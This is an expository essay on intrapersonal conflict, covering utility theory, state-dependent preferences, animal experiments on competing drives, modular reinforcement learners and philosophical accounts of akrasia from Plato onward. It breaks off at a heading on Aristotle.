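# Intrapersonal conflict among drives and multi-agent models of the mind

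## What it would take for a person to have one utility function

Intrapersonal conflict is conflict within a single person. For example, someone may want both to finish a piece of work and to go to bed, or a smoker may buy cigarettes on the way to an appointment about quitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) places Plato and Bishop Butler in a long tradition of comparing such a person to a state whose citizens disagree. More recently, economists, psychologists and decision theorists have built formal models in which one person consists of several agents, each with its own goals. These models depart from the simpler picture that economics usually starts from, in which a person has one ranking of everything that could happen and picks the highest-ranked option available. To judge how far real people depart from that picture, we need to know exactly what it requires,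 which is less than most people suppose.

### Rankings and the numbers that stand for them

A preference is a comparison, so a person prefers tea to coffee if they rank tea above coffee, however strongly or mildly they feel about either. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, treat a person's preferences as the answers to a long questionnaire. For every pair of options, the person says that they prefer the first, prefer the second, or are indifferent, meaning they find the two equally desirable. Economists write x ≽ y when the person likes x at least as much as y.

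The answers form a ranking if they meet two conditions. The first, completeness, is that the person has an answer for every pair. Someone choosing among tea, coffee and juice has complete preferences if they can compare tea with coffee, tea with juice and coffee with juice, even if they like some of them equally. The second, transitivity, is that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. A person who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as juice, must like tea at least as much as juice.

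A utility function gives every option a number, so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. If there are finitely many options, a utility function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences that follow the order of numbers must have both properties, because any two numbers can be compared and "at least as large as" is transitive. To show that complete and transitive preferences over a finite set have a utility function, Osborne and Rubinstein construct one. They give the number 1 to the option or options the person likes least, 2 to the worst of the remainder, and so on until every option has a number. Their example is a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats and a customer who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible. If r is the row and c the column, u = 50r − c + 1 numbers the seats from 1 to 2,000 in the customer's order.

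These numbers show only the order, so any others that rise in the same order would do as well. It therefore means nothing to say that one seat has twice the utility of another. Theories of choice under risk add further conditions that give the gaps between the numbers a meaning. "Utility is an indicator of preference", in the words of *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the foundations of economics. It is not a kind of pleasure that people try to collect, so people can have a utility function whether they care about helping others, saving money or nothing but beetles.

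When there are infinitely many options, a complete and transitive ranking may have no utility function that represents it. Suppose each option has two features, each of which can take any value from 0 to 1, and a person ranks options by the first feature, using the second only to break ties. This ranking is complete and transitive. If a utility function u represented it, then for each value a of the first feature, u(a, 0) and u(a, 1) would have to differ, and the intervals between them could not overlap for different values of a. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that no other interval contains, which is impossible because there are more values between 0 and 1 than there are fractions. This exception matters little in practice, because real menus are finite.

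### Do people meet the two conditions?

Few economists think that everyone meets these conditions all the time. Osborne and Rubinstein put 36 questions about pairs of holiday packages to anyone willing to answer. The nine packages differed in city, hotel, food and price. By April 2018 about 1,300 people had replied, and only 15% gave fully transitive answers. The median respondent was inconsistent on 6 of the 84 sets of three packages. Two of the nine packages were the same Paris weekend with its features listed in a different order. Almost everyone called those two equal, but a quarter contradicted themselves when comparing them with a third, slightly cheaper Paris weekend. The questionnaire was exhausting, and people who see their own intransitivities tend to be embarrassed and change their answers, so the 15% figure reflects how people answer under strain more than their settled tastes.

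The best-known argument that preferences ought to be transitive is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap to a stamp they like better. Starting with A, they pay a dealer to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. They now have their original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that the collector will always pay for the next swap, whatever they have already paid, but a collector who noticed the pattern might stop. Indifference can also fail to be transitive because people can't detect small differences. A coffee drinker who can't taste a single grain of sugar may be indifferent between each cup and the next in a row of a thousand, each a grain sweeter than the last, and still strongly prefer the first cup to the last.

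A person can have one utility function only if their preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options they either prefer one or count the two as equally good. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) notes that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the modern theory of utility its axioms, called completeness "very dubious". The game theorist Robert Aumann found it hard to accept even as an ideal. The essay *Why Subagents?* gives an example of incomplete preferences, in which someone will not trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. Someone who was indifferent would swap in either direction, and if they liked olives, they would gladly give up the pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one with a few free olives. A person with incomplete preferences may like olives and still refuse that trade.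 One utility function can't represent this refusal, because if the two plain pizzas had the same utility, mushroom with olives would have a higher one.

Some gaps in a person's preferences close with a little thought, because the person already had a definite ranking but had not yet worked it out. Others could close in several ways, and nothing settles which. Some may never close. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

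Mathematicians represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one. The person likes x at least as much as y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high a number as y. For the pizzas, two functions are enough, one that rises with pepperoni and one that rises with mushroom. A pizza with both toppings ranks above a pizza with either alone, and the two single-topping pizzas remain unranked. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) treats such a preference as the agreement of several complete rankings. This representation means only that the person chooses as if a unanimous committee were deciding, not that the rankings are separate voices in the head.

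### Several motives, one function

A person can have many motives and still have one utility function. Take a shopper who wants a good kettle but also wants to spend little, and who treats each point of quality as worth £10. A kettle that scores 8 and costs £50 has a utility of 80 − 50 = 30. One that scores 5 and costs £25 has a utility of 25, and one that scores 9 and costs £75 has a utility of 15. The shopper buys the first. They may dislike the price and wish they had the £75 kettle, but one function describes everything they do, and it predicts that they will switch to the £25 kettle if the price of the first rises above £55.

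Whether a person has one utility function depends on how their motives combine. Suppose the shopper instead has three criteria and chooses whichever kettle wins on most of them. From best to worst, the kettles rank a, b, c on price; b, c, a on quality; and c, a, b on looks. Kettle a beats b on price and looks, b beats c on price and quality, and c beats a on quality and looks. Each criterion gives a consistent ranking, but the shopper's overall preferences are circular. If the shopper instead prefers one kettle to another only when all three criteria agree, their preferences are incomplete. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause proved in 1986 that no rule for merging several such rankings into one meets four plausible conditions and always gives a complete and transitive result. Their theorem applies to rules that use only the order of the options under each motive. The shopper with the £10 rate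 avoids the problem by also using amounts, which is why a stable rate of exchange between motives matters so much in what follows.

Some philosophers doubt that people have such rates. Robert Nozick held that reasons have no weights until a person assigns them while deciding. If so, the person arrived at the £10 by deliberating this afternoon, and may arrive at a different figure tomorrow.

### Hunger, and the price of adding it to the description

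Hunger shifts the rate at which people trade health for taste. In *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice*, March and Gluth (2025) had 70 people choose between pairs of foods, once when hungry and once after a protein shake. Each food appeared as a picture beside a nutritional grade. People favoured the tastier food both times, but more strongly when hungry. In the model that best fitted their choices and response times, hunger raised the weight on taste relative to health. The effect on choices between tasty and healthy foods was modest, and clearer when the researchers sorted the foods by calories or by how much people wanted them.

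A person who values pie more when hungry than when full can still have one utility function. The standard approach in economics is to have the function rank outcomes together with bodily states. Bushong (2025), in *Behavioral Economics*, writes this as u(pie, hungry) > u(pie, full), which treats pie for a hungry person and pie for a full one as different things. Preferences of this form are called state-dependent. Including the state is reasonable because people's preferences usually depend on circumstances. Whether someone prefers coffee or beer, for example, depends on whether it is breakfast time or a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn.

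It has a drawback, though. Nothing in the mathematics limits how much one may add to the description of an option, so a utility function can be made to fit any behaviour, and then it predicts nothing. Suppose Jack prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If the first option is described as "x when the alternative is y" and the last as "x when the alternative is z", they become different options and the cycle vanishes. Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, also points out that any choices at all fit a person who is indifferent between everything. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay on whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals, gives the extreme case of a creature that only twitches, which maximises a utility function that ranks exactly those twitches highest.

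The philosopher John Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Suppose a polite guest declines the last apple in a bowl but would take an apple if there were also an orange. Broome's rule allows these choices to be consistent, because taking the last piece of fruit is rude and it is reasonable to care about rudeness. The rule does not do the same for the choices about the Paris weekend, since nobody has reason to care whether the hotel comes before the food in a list. A difference in hunger easily meets Broome's condition. But the rule requires a prior view of what it is rational to care about, which the bare theory of utility was supposed to do without.

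Experiments can also test a state-dependent utility function, provided the observer measures hunger separately from the choice, by hours without food or by asking. In *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice*, March, Ting and colleagues (2026) expected hunger to make people more impatient and more selfish as well as keener on tasty food. They tested 70 people after an overnight fast, with and without a shake, on choices between foods, between book vouchers now or later, and about splitting money with a charity. Only the food choices changed. So one function can describe these people, with a hunger term that applies only to food.

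State-dependence also has difficulty explaining choices people make for later. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), participants chose between fruit and junk food to be received a week later, and their hunger when choosing affected what they picked. If what matters is how hungry one is when eating, hunger when choosing should make no difference. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) describes the general pattern, in which people exaggerate how similar their future tastes will be to their present ones. One could also add "hungry while choosing" to the description, but the utility function would then treat a mistake as a taste.

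### Three kinds of conflict

Ordinary talk of being "torn" covers at least three different situations, which call for different evidence.

In a trade-off between motives, several motives favour different options and one stable rule weighs them, as with the shopper and the kettles. The evidence for a trade-off is a pattern of choices without reversals, and Sydney Afriat found the exact test for purchases. A shopper who buys one basket when another was cheaper has shown that they prefer the first. If no chain of these preferences leads back to the basket it started from, a single utility function fits all the purchases, provided that the shopper always has some use for a little more. The test doesn't depend on how the shopper feels, because even an agonising decision can follow a stable rule.

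A person's choices are inconsistent when no single stable ranking can reproduce them. To show this, an observer must find choices that go in a circle or reverse while the options and relevant circumstances stay the same. For example, a holidaymaker might prefer a weekend in Paris to a rival trip when the page lists the hotel first, but prefer the rival when it lists the food first. A preference might also reverse only because a reward has come near. Neither case requires a second agent to explain it, since carelessness or a shortcut in reading the page could produce it.

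Strategic conflict requires more than tastes that change with a person's state. Parts or temporary states of the person must act to constrain, outwit or bargain with one another. Strong evidence of this is a person paying to have fewer options. Someone with one stable ranking has no reason to do so, because whatever they would pick from the smaller set is also in the larger one. A man who hands a friend £50, with instructions to give it away if he smokes before Sunday, expects to want a cigarette on Saturday and is acting now to constrain his later self. By contrast, a woman with state-dependent tastes, full after lunch, puts a pie in the fridge because she knows she will enjoy it when she is hungry. A woman in strategic conflict asks her flatmate to hide the pie because, unlike the first woman, she disagrees with her later self about what a hungry person should eat. Precautions that take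 little money or effort are weaker evidence of conflict, because people may take them for other reasons, such as hiding a pie so that a flatmate won't eat it.

Whether a person has one ranking of preferences or several matters to anyone who tries to act on what people want. Welfare economics aims to move people up their own rankings, which assumes that each person has one and that it tracks their good. Amartya Sen, in a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), doubted that one ordering could represent a person's interests, welfare, ideals and actual choices all at once. A therapist with a client who smokes but wishes they didn't want to must decide which desire to support. Designers of AI systems that learn people's wishes from their answers and choices face the same decision. If a person has several rankings, or an incomplete one, a system built to assume a single complete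 ranking will fill in the rest itself.

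## How hunger, thirst, fear and other drives compete for control of behaviour

A drive is an internal state, such as hunger or fear, that pushes behaviour towards one kind of goal. An animal's needs are hard to postpone, and several usually arise together. A mouse can be hungry, thirsty, frightened and interested in a mate all at once, but it can't eat and drink at the same instant, or run towards food while fleeing an owl beside it. Its brain has to settle on one action at a time and decide when to switch to another.

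Aristotle asked whether a person who was equally hungry and thirsty, and equally far from food and drink, would stay stuck between them. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass. Real animals don't get stuck, and how they avoid it bears on whether drives are more like weights on one scale or rival agents.

### Hungry and thirsty mice

Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, gave mice the problem of Buridan's donkey, a choice between food and water, hundreds of times in a row. They restricted the food and water of 15 mice, held each mouse's head still and placed two spouts at equal distances from its mouth. One spout gave water and the other gave liquid food, which was salty enough that mice ignored it unless they were hungry. One odour meant that both rewards were available, and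 the mouse received a drop of about 5 microlitres from whichever spout it licked first. On a third of the trials, a different odour meant that there was no reward. Each mouse continued until it wanted no more food or water.

Mice with two competing needs chose one reward many times in a row, then switched abruptly to a long run of the other. They did not satisfy one need completely before turning to the other, serve the greater need until the two were level and then alternate, or choose at random. When the two needs were roughly balanced, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90% of the time. Bout lengths fitted a process with a constant chance of switching, about 6% at each choice, which gives an average bout of about 16 choices. What the mouse had collected earlier did not noticeably affect when it switched.

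The thirstier a mouse was relative to its hunger, the more often it chose water. But its previous choice predicted the next one better than its needs did, and it generally repeated that choice more than 80% of the time even when the other need was greater. The researchers measured thirst by how many more water rewards the mouse collected before it stopped, and hunger by how many more food rewards it collected. Because this measure comes from the behaviour it is meant to explain, it should if anything have made need look like a better predictor than it is.

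The team then used light to raise thirst artificially in a few mice. They did this by making some neurons in the subfornical organ, a small structure deep in the brain, sensitive to light. These neurons normally respond when the body's fluids become too concentrated. Ten seconds of light sometimes made a sated mouse start drinking or a hungry one switch from food to water, and sometimes did nothing. The mice continued to choose water more often for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

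In seven mice, the researchers also recorded from hundreds of neurons at once, using four probes that passed through the frontal cortex, striatum, thalamus, hypothalamus and midbrain. They concentrated on the second before each odour, when the mouse could not know which odour was coming or when. In about a fifth of the neurons, the firing rate during that second carried information about which reward the mouse would choose next. Using all the neurons together, the researchers could predict the choice with high accuracy. The predictions were equally good whether or not the previous trial had brought a reward, so the activity was not just an after-effect of the last drink. Small face and body movements also predicted the choice, but less well.

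### A goal that drifts over a landscape

Richman and colleagues explain these results with a model from the physics of small particles in a liquid. Picture a ball on an uneven surface with three hollows, one for water, one for food and one for everything else. The ball's position stands for the current pattern of activity in the neurons that carry the goal. Thirst deepens the water hollow and hunger deepens the food hollow. If x is the position, T is thirst and H is hunger, the height of the surface is

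U(x) = −log[sT·φ_w(x) + sH·φ_f(x) + φ_o(x)]

Each φ is a bell-shaped curve centred on one of the hollows, and s sets how much thirst and hunger count against other needs. In each short interval dt, the ball moves by

−g·∇U·dt + n·√dt·(random draw)

The first term rolls the ball downhill at a rate that depends on g. The second jolts it in a random direction by an amount that depends on n. When the odour signals a reward, the mouse licks for water if the ball is in the water zone, licks for food if it is in the food zone, and does nothing if it is in the third zone. Each drink lowers T after a delay, which makes the water hollow shallower, and each drop of food lowers H in the same way.

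The ball usually stays near the bottom of its hollow because a single jolt is small compared with the climb out, and this produces the long bouts. Occasionally a run of jolts carries the ball over the ridge and it rolls quickly down the other side, producing a sudden switch. The chance of escape per unit of time is roughly proportional to exp(−gΔU/n²), where ΔU is the height of the climb, so deepening a hollow a little makes escape much rarer. If the needs are balanced and the escape rate is ω in both directions, the probability that the ball is in the same hollow after time t is ½ + ½e^(−2ωt), which starts at 1 and falls towards one half. Mice should therefore switch more often after a longer wait, even if their needs have not changed. They did, although the model accounted for only about 41% of the variation in how often they switched.

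The researchers fitted three numbers, g, n and s, to the mice's choices alone, then compared the model with the neural recordings. At a switch, neural activity moved quickly between the food pattern and the water pattern, as the ball does once it has crossed the ridge. Just before a switch, the activity predicted the next choice poorly. In another test, the researchers removed the spouts and odours and stimulated the thirst neurons. Activity moved towards the water pattern in some ten-second periods but not others, then drifted back slowly, much as in the simulations. This match is less impressive than the others because the researchers had to multiply g by 3.3 to reproduce the effects of stimulation on behaviour.

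If the model is right, the donkey already has a goal when the hay and water appear, so it never has to compare them when it chooses. If it has to wait, its goal may change even if its needs don't.

It is less clear whether something in the brain triggers the switch. Richman and colleagues needed no trigger in their model and found none in their recordings, but they sampled only a small fraction of the brain and accept that they could have missed one. *Balancing acts* (Korotkova, 2026), a review of research on the lateral hypothalamus, describes a candidate. Rhythmic activity at 15 to 30 cycles per second appears in this region about two seconds before an animal switches activities. When experimenters disrupted this rhythm, animals persisted in what they were already doing, such as eating without a break or pursuing another animal. Both accounts could be correct, since a region may be necessary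 for switching without determining when the switch happens.

### Hunger against company, danger and young

Hunger and thirst are an unusual pair of competing drives, because an animal needs both food and water and can have one within a second of the other. Hunger also competes with drives whose goals are much less similar, such as mating. In *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019) put a sexually receptive female into a male mouse's home cage for 20 minutes. The male had either eaten freely, gone without food for 18 or 48 hours, or eaten freely but had his AgRP neurons, a group in the hypothalamus that drives feeding, switched on with light. With food in the cage, hungrier males spent less time mating, and males in every state ate less than they did when alone. With no food in the cage, hungry males spent about as much time mating as fed ones. A single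 ranking that takes hunger into account explains all of these results, because hunger gives a male a reason to leave the female only if there is something to eat.

The ranking of needs can change with circumstances, unlike in popular versions of Abraham Maslow's "hierarchy of needs". Ladd and Simpson (2025), in *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility*, covered male fruit flies in dust, starved them or gave them a virgin female, in various combinations. Dusty flies usually groomed first, but they broke off to feed if they were hungry enough and to court if a female was there, alternating between behaviours in short bouts. Feeding bouts averaged 13.6 seconds when food was the only attraction and 3.55 seconds when the fly was also dusty and had a female nearby. With all three present, only 60% of flies fed during the five minutes, and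 none sang the courtship song that males make with their wings. The order was also partly genetic, since a second laboratory strain groomed much more than the first. Ladd and Simpson silenced or activated several groups of neurons in search of a common decision centre. None of these changes affected all the choices, but they tested too few groups to rule out such a centre.

Fear can keep an animal from food, but hunger can weaken its effect. In *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict* (Bodas, Demirci and colleagues, 2026), a male fly had to cross a strip that delivered 75-volt shocks to reach yeasty food. About 70% of flies that had starved for 24 hours crossed within five minutes, compared with only a few of the fed flies. Starved flies that could not smell food stayed back like the fed ones. Certain neurons in the fly's brain respond to shock, and silencing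 them made even fed flies more willing to enter the strip. Hunger, through a signalling molecule called leucokinin, makes another group of neurons respond more strongly to the smell of food, and these suppress the shock neurons. The shock neurons of starved flies therefore responded only weakly when the flies could smell food, but normally when they could not.

Behaviour alone doesn't show whether hunger makes the food worth more or the shock matter less. The recordings suggest that the shock matters less, at least in these neurons. Either way, the behaviour is a sensible trade-off, because a shock is worth bearing only if it leads to food. One group of neurons suppresses another, but this does not make them agents in conflict, just as a thermostat that switches off a boiler is not in conflict with it. Similarly, two active regions in brain scans of people resisting temptation are not necessarily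 two selves.

Virgin female mice usually ignore pups or look after them, but Cao, Ammari and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression*, found that about 60% attacked pups after a few hours without food. They did not become more aggressive towards adults or prey, and their results on anxiety tests did not change. Activating the AgRP neurons made sated females attack pups too. Some branches of these neurons lead to the medial preoptic area, a hub for parental behaviour. Stimulating only those branches for 30 minutes before the mice met the pups made all five mice aggressive, while 15 minutes had no effect.

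Food-deprived female mice that attacked differed from those that did not in the stage of their reproductive cycle, not in how hungry they were. The share that became aggressive ranged from 32% to 70% across the cycle and varied with the ratio of the hormone progesterone to the hormone oestradiol. Removing the oestradiol receptor from the medial preoptic area made every food-deprived female attack, compared with the 40% predicted from the stages of their cycles. Removing the progesterone receptor cut the share to 23%, against a predicted 53%. Neither change produced attacks in mice that had eaten.

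These attacks are hard to explain as a way of getting food. AgRP neurons normally become less active when an animal detects food, but they became more active when the hungry females investigated pups, which suggests that the females did not see the pups as a meal. Unlike in the fasting people whom March, Ting and colleagues tested, hunger in these mice changed how they treated something unrelated to eating. One ranking can still describe the behaviour if it includes both hunger and hormones, but hunger must do more in it than raise the value of food. Experience also matters. Jamieson and Kohl (2026), in the review *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, report that food deprivation did not produce attacks in virgin females that had already spent time around pups. They also report that the presence of pups reduces how much a hungry mouse eats.

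### Why a brain might keep its needs apart

A designer who wanted an animal to look after several needs could simply add them up. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a way of doing this in 2014, for use in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The body has several quantities to keep near a set level, such as water and blood sugar. If h_i is the present level of quantity i and h_i* is its set level, the total drive is

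D(H) = (Σ_i |h_i* − h_i|ⁿ)^(1/m)

and the reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

r_t = D(H_t) − D(H_{t+1})

Suppose the set level is 5 for both food and water, and an animal is at 2 for food and 4 for water. With n = 4 and m = 2, its drive is √(3⁴ + 1⁴), or about 9.06. One unit of food lowers this to √(2⁴ + 1⁴), about 4.12, for a reward of 4.93. One unit of water lowers it only to 9, for a reward of 0.06. The formula makes the larger deficit far more urgent and sets an exchange rate between food and water that changes with the state of the body. An animal that maximised this reward would weigh its different motives using a single utility function.

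Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared a learner that combined its needs into one reward with a learner that kept them separate. Each simulated animal lived on a grid with four resources in different places. It could see the squares around it and its own four internal levels, which fell steadily, and it had 30,000 steps to learn. The first learner had one neural network trained on the combined reward. The second, modular learner had four smaller networks, each rewarded for one need only. At every step, each of the four networks scored every possible move, and the animal made the move with the highest total. Both designs had the same number of adjustable parameters, about 1.09 million.

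The single learner did well only if it moved at random for a long time at the start. The modular learner did as well or better with almost no random movement. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when the animal goes somewhere to satisfy one need, the networks for the other three learn about a place they would not have chosen. Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the animal had experienced. The single learner then lost control of its other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular learner kept them steady. The group's later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports the same advantages in a range of simulated environments and finds that the modular design also copes better as the number of needs grows.

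The single learner and the four-network design differ in their goals as well as their structure, which may explain some of the difference in performance. In the example above, a separate food network would get a reward of 3² − 2² = 5 for a unit of food, and a water network 1² − 0² = 1 for a unit of water. The modular animal therefore values the food five times as much as the water, while the single learner values it about 90 times as much. The four networks also do not bargain, since their scores are simply added together. The results give a reason for a brain to learn about its needs separately, which is a weaker claim than that the needs behave as agents.

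In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents* (2006), Adi Livnat and Nicholas Pippenger showed mathematically that the best brain possible within a given limit on computing capacity can consist of agents that conflict with one another. They counted a part of the system as an agent if it behaved as though it were maximising a utility function of its own. Such conflict looks wasteful because evolution shapes the animal as a whole, and a brain with unlimited computing power could work out the best action for every situation without any part opposing another.

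Suppose an animal must either forage or hide. The right choice depends on how hungry it is, how strongly it smells food, and the size and speed of any shadow overhead. A circuit that combined all of this properly might need more neurons than the animal can support. A smaller circuit could have one unit that responds to hunger and the smell of food by promoting foraging, another that responds to shadows by promoting hiding, and a junction where the stronger signal wins. Each unit acts like an agent with one goal, and would achieve more of that goal if the other were inactive. But the animal would starve without the first unit and get eaten without the second. If no other circuit of the same size does better, natural selection will preserve the conflict between them.

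The argument shows that such a brain could exist, but not that ours is one. It also relies on a broad definition of an agent. Almost any behaviour fits some utility function, so finding one for a group of neurons is weak evidence that the group is pursuing a goal.

The evolutionary biologist David Haig has described a conflict in which the two sides really have different interests, because different outcomes would leave more copies of each. Most genes work the same way whichever parent they came from, but mammals have a small number for which only the copy inherited from the mother, or only the copy inherited from the father, is active. Suppose a woman has children by different men. A gene that a child inherited from her has a one-in-two chance of also being in each half-sibling on her side, while a gene from the child's father has essentially no chance. Selection therefore favours paternal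 genes that lead the child to take more from its mother, and maternal genes that restrain it. In mice, the gene for a growth factor called Igf2 is active mainly in the copy inherited from the father, and the gene for a receptor that removes the factor is active mainly in the copy inherited from the mother. Haig has extended the idea to behaviour. Children with Prader–Willi syndrome, who lack working paternal copies of certain genes on chromosome 15, suckle weakly as babies, as the theory predicts. They later develop an insatiable appetite, which is harder to explain. Haig suggests that a weaned child who readily eats other food is less of a burden on its mother. The theory could explain why two influences on appetite oppose each other, but the opposed genes are not two agents whose argument a person could feel.

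### What a single chooser would do

Bouts and sudden switches look like control passing from one agent to another, but a single chooser would also behave this way if switching had a cost. Suppose that the discomfort of being hungry and thirsty is H² + T², with each reward reducing one of them by 1. Since H² + T² = ½(H + T)² + ½(T − H)², and every reward lowers the sum H + T by the same amount, the choice between food and water affects only the gap, T − H. In a bout of b rewards the gap runs from b/2 to −b/2, so its square averages b²/12 and the discomfort it causes averages b²/24. If each switch costs c, the cost per reward is

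b²/24 + c/b

and this is smallest when b³ = 12c. A switch that costs nothing leads to constant alternation. A cost of 18 leads to bouts of six, and a cost eight times higher doubles their length. One stable rule weighs everything here, so behaviour in bouts is no evidence of more than a trade-off.

The behaviour of Ladd and Simpson's flies is fairly consistent with this reading. The flies had food and a female in a chamber less than 16 millimetres across, where switching activities takes little time or effort, so an animal choosing between activities would be expected to do each in short bouts. Ladd and Simpson note that the alternation could also arise if drives fade at different speeds.

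The behaviour of mice is harder to explain with this rule. Richman and colleagues also tested mice that could run around a chamber with a lever and a reward port for each need. To collect the same reward twice, a mouse had to run diagonally across the chamber and back, so after every reward it passed through the centre, where it was equally far from both options. Switching involved no extra distance, yet the mice still chose in bouts. Refocusing on a new goal may take mental effort, which could explain the bouts, and one could test this by making switches harder and seeing whether the bouts lengthen. The randomness of the mice's choices is a bigger problem for the rule. A chooser following it would switch whenever the gap between its needs reached a fixed size, so its bouts would all be about the same length. The lengths of the mice's bouts varied as if a weighted coin settled each one, a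 longer wait made a switch more likely, and the same ten seconds of artificial thirst changed the choice only sometimes.

These results show more than a trade-off between hunger and thirst. A mouse with the same needs in front of the same spouts chose food at one moment and water at another, and it often stuck with its last choice when the other need was greater. No stable ranking based only on the options and the two needs can produce this pattern, unless the mouse was indifferent each time. The choices become consistent if the mouse's current goal is counted as part of its state. That move is often ad hoc, but it is less so here because the experimenters could read the goal from the mouse's neurons before it chose. Still, it is odd to call a goal that changes at random a preference. The choices are inconsistent in the strict sense, and noise in a single system is enough to explain them.

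None of these experiments shows strategic conflict. When a mouse's goal shifted from food to water, nothing in its behaviour suggested that it had tried to prevent the change while it was seeking food. To show strategic conflict, an experimenter would have to give the mouse a way to block the water spout in advance and find that it gave up food to do so.

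## Akrasia: acting against one's own better judgement

In philosophy, akrasia means acting freely and knowingly against what one judges best. For example, a teacher sincerely decides that it is time to turn off the television and mark essays, but stays on the sofa. The encyclopedia article *Weakness of the Will* explains that the Greek word joins a negative prefix to *kratos*, or power, and that the missing power is power over oneself. A mouse that keeps choosing food when it is thirstier than it is hungry does not show akrasia, because nothing suggests that it has an opinion about what it ought to choose.

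Akrasia is more puzzling than an ordinary conflict between two motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) describes Jimmy, who chooses a chocolate mousse over a bowl of dry cereal although he thinks the cereal is healthier. His choice is not puzzling, because health is only one consideration and he may think the pleasure outweighs it. Joseph, by contrast, does one thing while convinced that another would be better all things considered. He has already weighed the pleasure, the price and everything else he cares about, so it is hard to see what else could motivate him to act against his judgement.

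Akrasia need not make a person's choices inconsistent. Someone who thinks every night that they should be in bed by eleven, but always stays up until one, chooses consistently. A single utility function fits all their choices, and an observer would learn of the conflict only by asking them.

### Socrates and the art of measurement

In Plato's *Protagoras* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates argues that nobody ever does what Joseph seems to do. He says most people think of knowledge as a slave that pleasure, fear or love can drag about. They say that a man drinks too much, knowing it is bad for him, because pleasure overcomes him. Socrates first has them agree that by "bad" they mean only that drinking brings more pain later, or takes away more pleasure, than the pleasure it gives now. "Good" and "pleasant" are then two names for one thing, so their explanation becomes that the man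 does what is bad, knowing it to be bad, because the good overcomes him. Suppose he knowingly accepts five units of pain tomorrow for three units of pleasure tonight. If pleasure and pain are all that count, and they are measured on one scale, he has no reason to accept this, so he must have miscounted. Socrates thinks that pleasures, like objects, look larger when they are near, so the drinker needs an "art of measurement". He concludes that what people call being overcome by pleasure is ignorance.

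Socrates' drinker has one scale of value and misreads it, so he is not in conflict with himself. Research on how people discount delayed rewards, which the next section covers, supports the idea that people overvalue rewards that are near. The argument is weaker where it assumes that pleasure is the only good and that a correct estimate always moves a person as much as it should. A drinker who can describe tomorrow's headache exactly and still pours another glass looks like a counterexample. Insisting that he cannot really know how bad it will be assumes the conclusion.

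The English philosopher R. M. Hare reached a similar conclusion in 1952 without relying on pleasure. He argued that judging that I ought to do something means accepting the command "Let me do it", and that anyone who sincerely accepts a command to themselves obeys it if they can. People who fail to obey must therefore either be unable to, as Hare thought Medea was when gripped by her passions, or be using "ought" to report what others think. If Hare were right, a person's free choices would always reveal their judgements.

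J. L. Austin's example of a diner suggests that people can act against their better judgement without losing control of themselves. At a formal college dinner, the diner takes two portions of an ice-cream dessert that has one portion for each guest, and he does so without snatching at the dish. Austin wrote that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

### The thirsty man who refuses to drink

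In Plato's *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey, 1930), Socrates holds a different view. He starts from the principle that the same part of a thing cannot act in opposite ways towards the same object at the same time. An archer seems to push and pull the bow at once, but one hand pushes and the other pulls. Some people are thirsty and still refuse to drink, so something in them must urge them to drink and something else must forbid it. Socrates calls the first appetite and the second reason.

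Socrates adds a third part of the soul, spirit, with the story of Leontius, who passed some corpses at the place of execution. Leontius wanted to look and was disgusted at wanting to. He covered his head for a while, then gave in, ran up to the bodies and told his eyes to take their fill. His anger opposed his desire, so Socrates concludes that anger is not a form of appetite. It is not reason either, because small children are full of anger before they can reason.

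Duncombe reports in *The Role of Relatives in Plato's Partition Argument* that commentators often object that the argument yields either too few parts of the soul or too many. If every clash of desires requires a new part, a man who wants both tea and coffee needs two appetites, and the number of parts has no obvious limit. But if wanting to drink and refusing to drink are not the right kind of opposites, one part is enough. The thirsty man who refuses to drink would then show only a trade-off between motives, like a single pair of scales with weights in both pans.

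The case of Leontius is harder to explain this way because he is furious with the desire he acted on. Even so, one person can disapprove of their own desire, as in Harry Frankfurt's account of desires about desires, discussed in a later section. Plato goes further, describing parts that rule, rebel and form alliances, and scholars disagree about whether he thought each part had its own beliefs and desires.

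### Aristotle on having knowledge and using it

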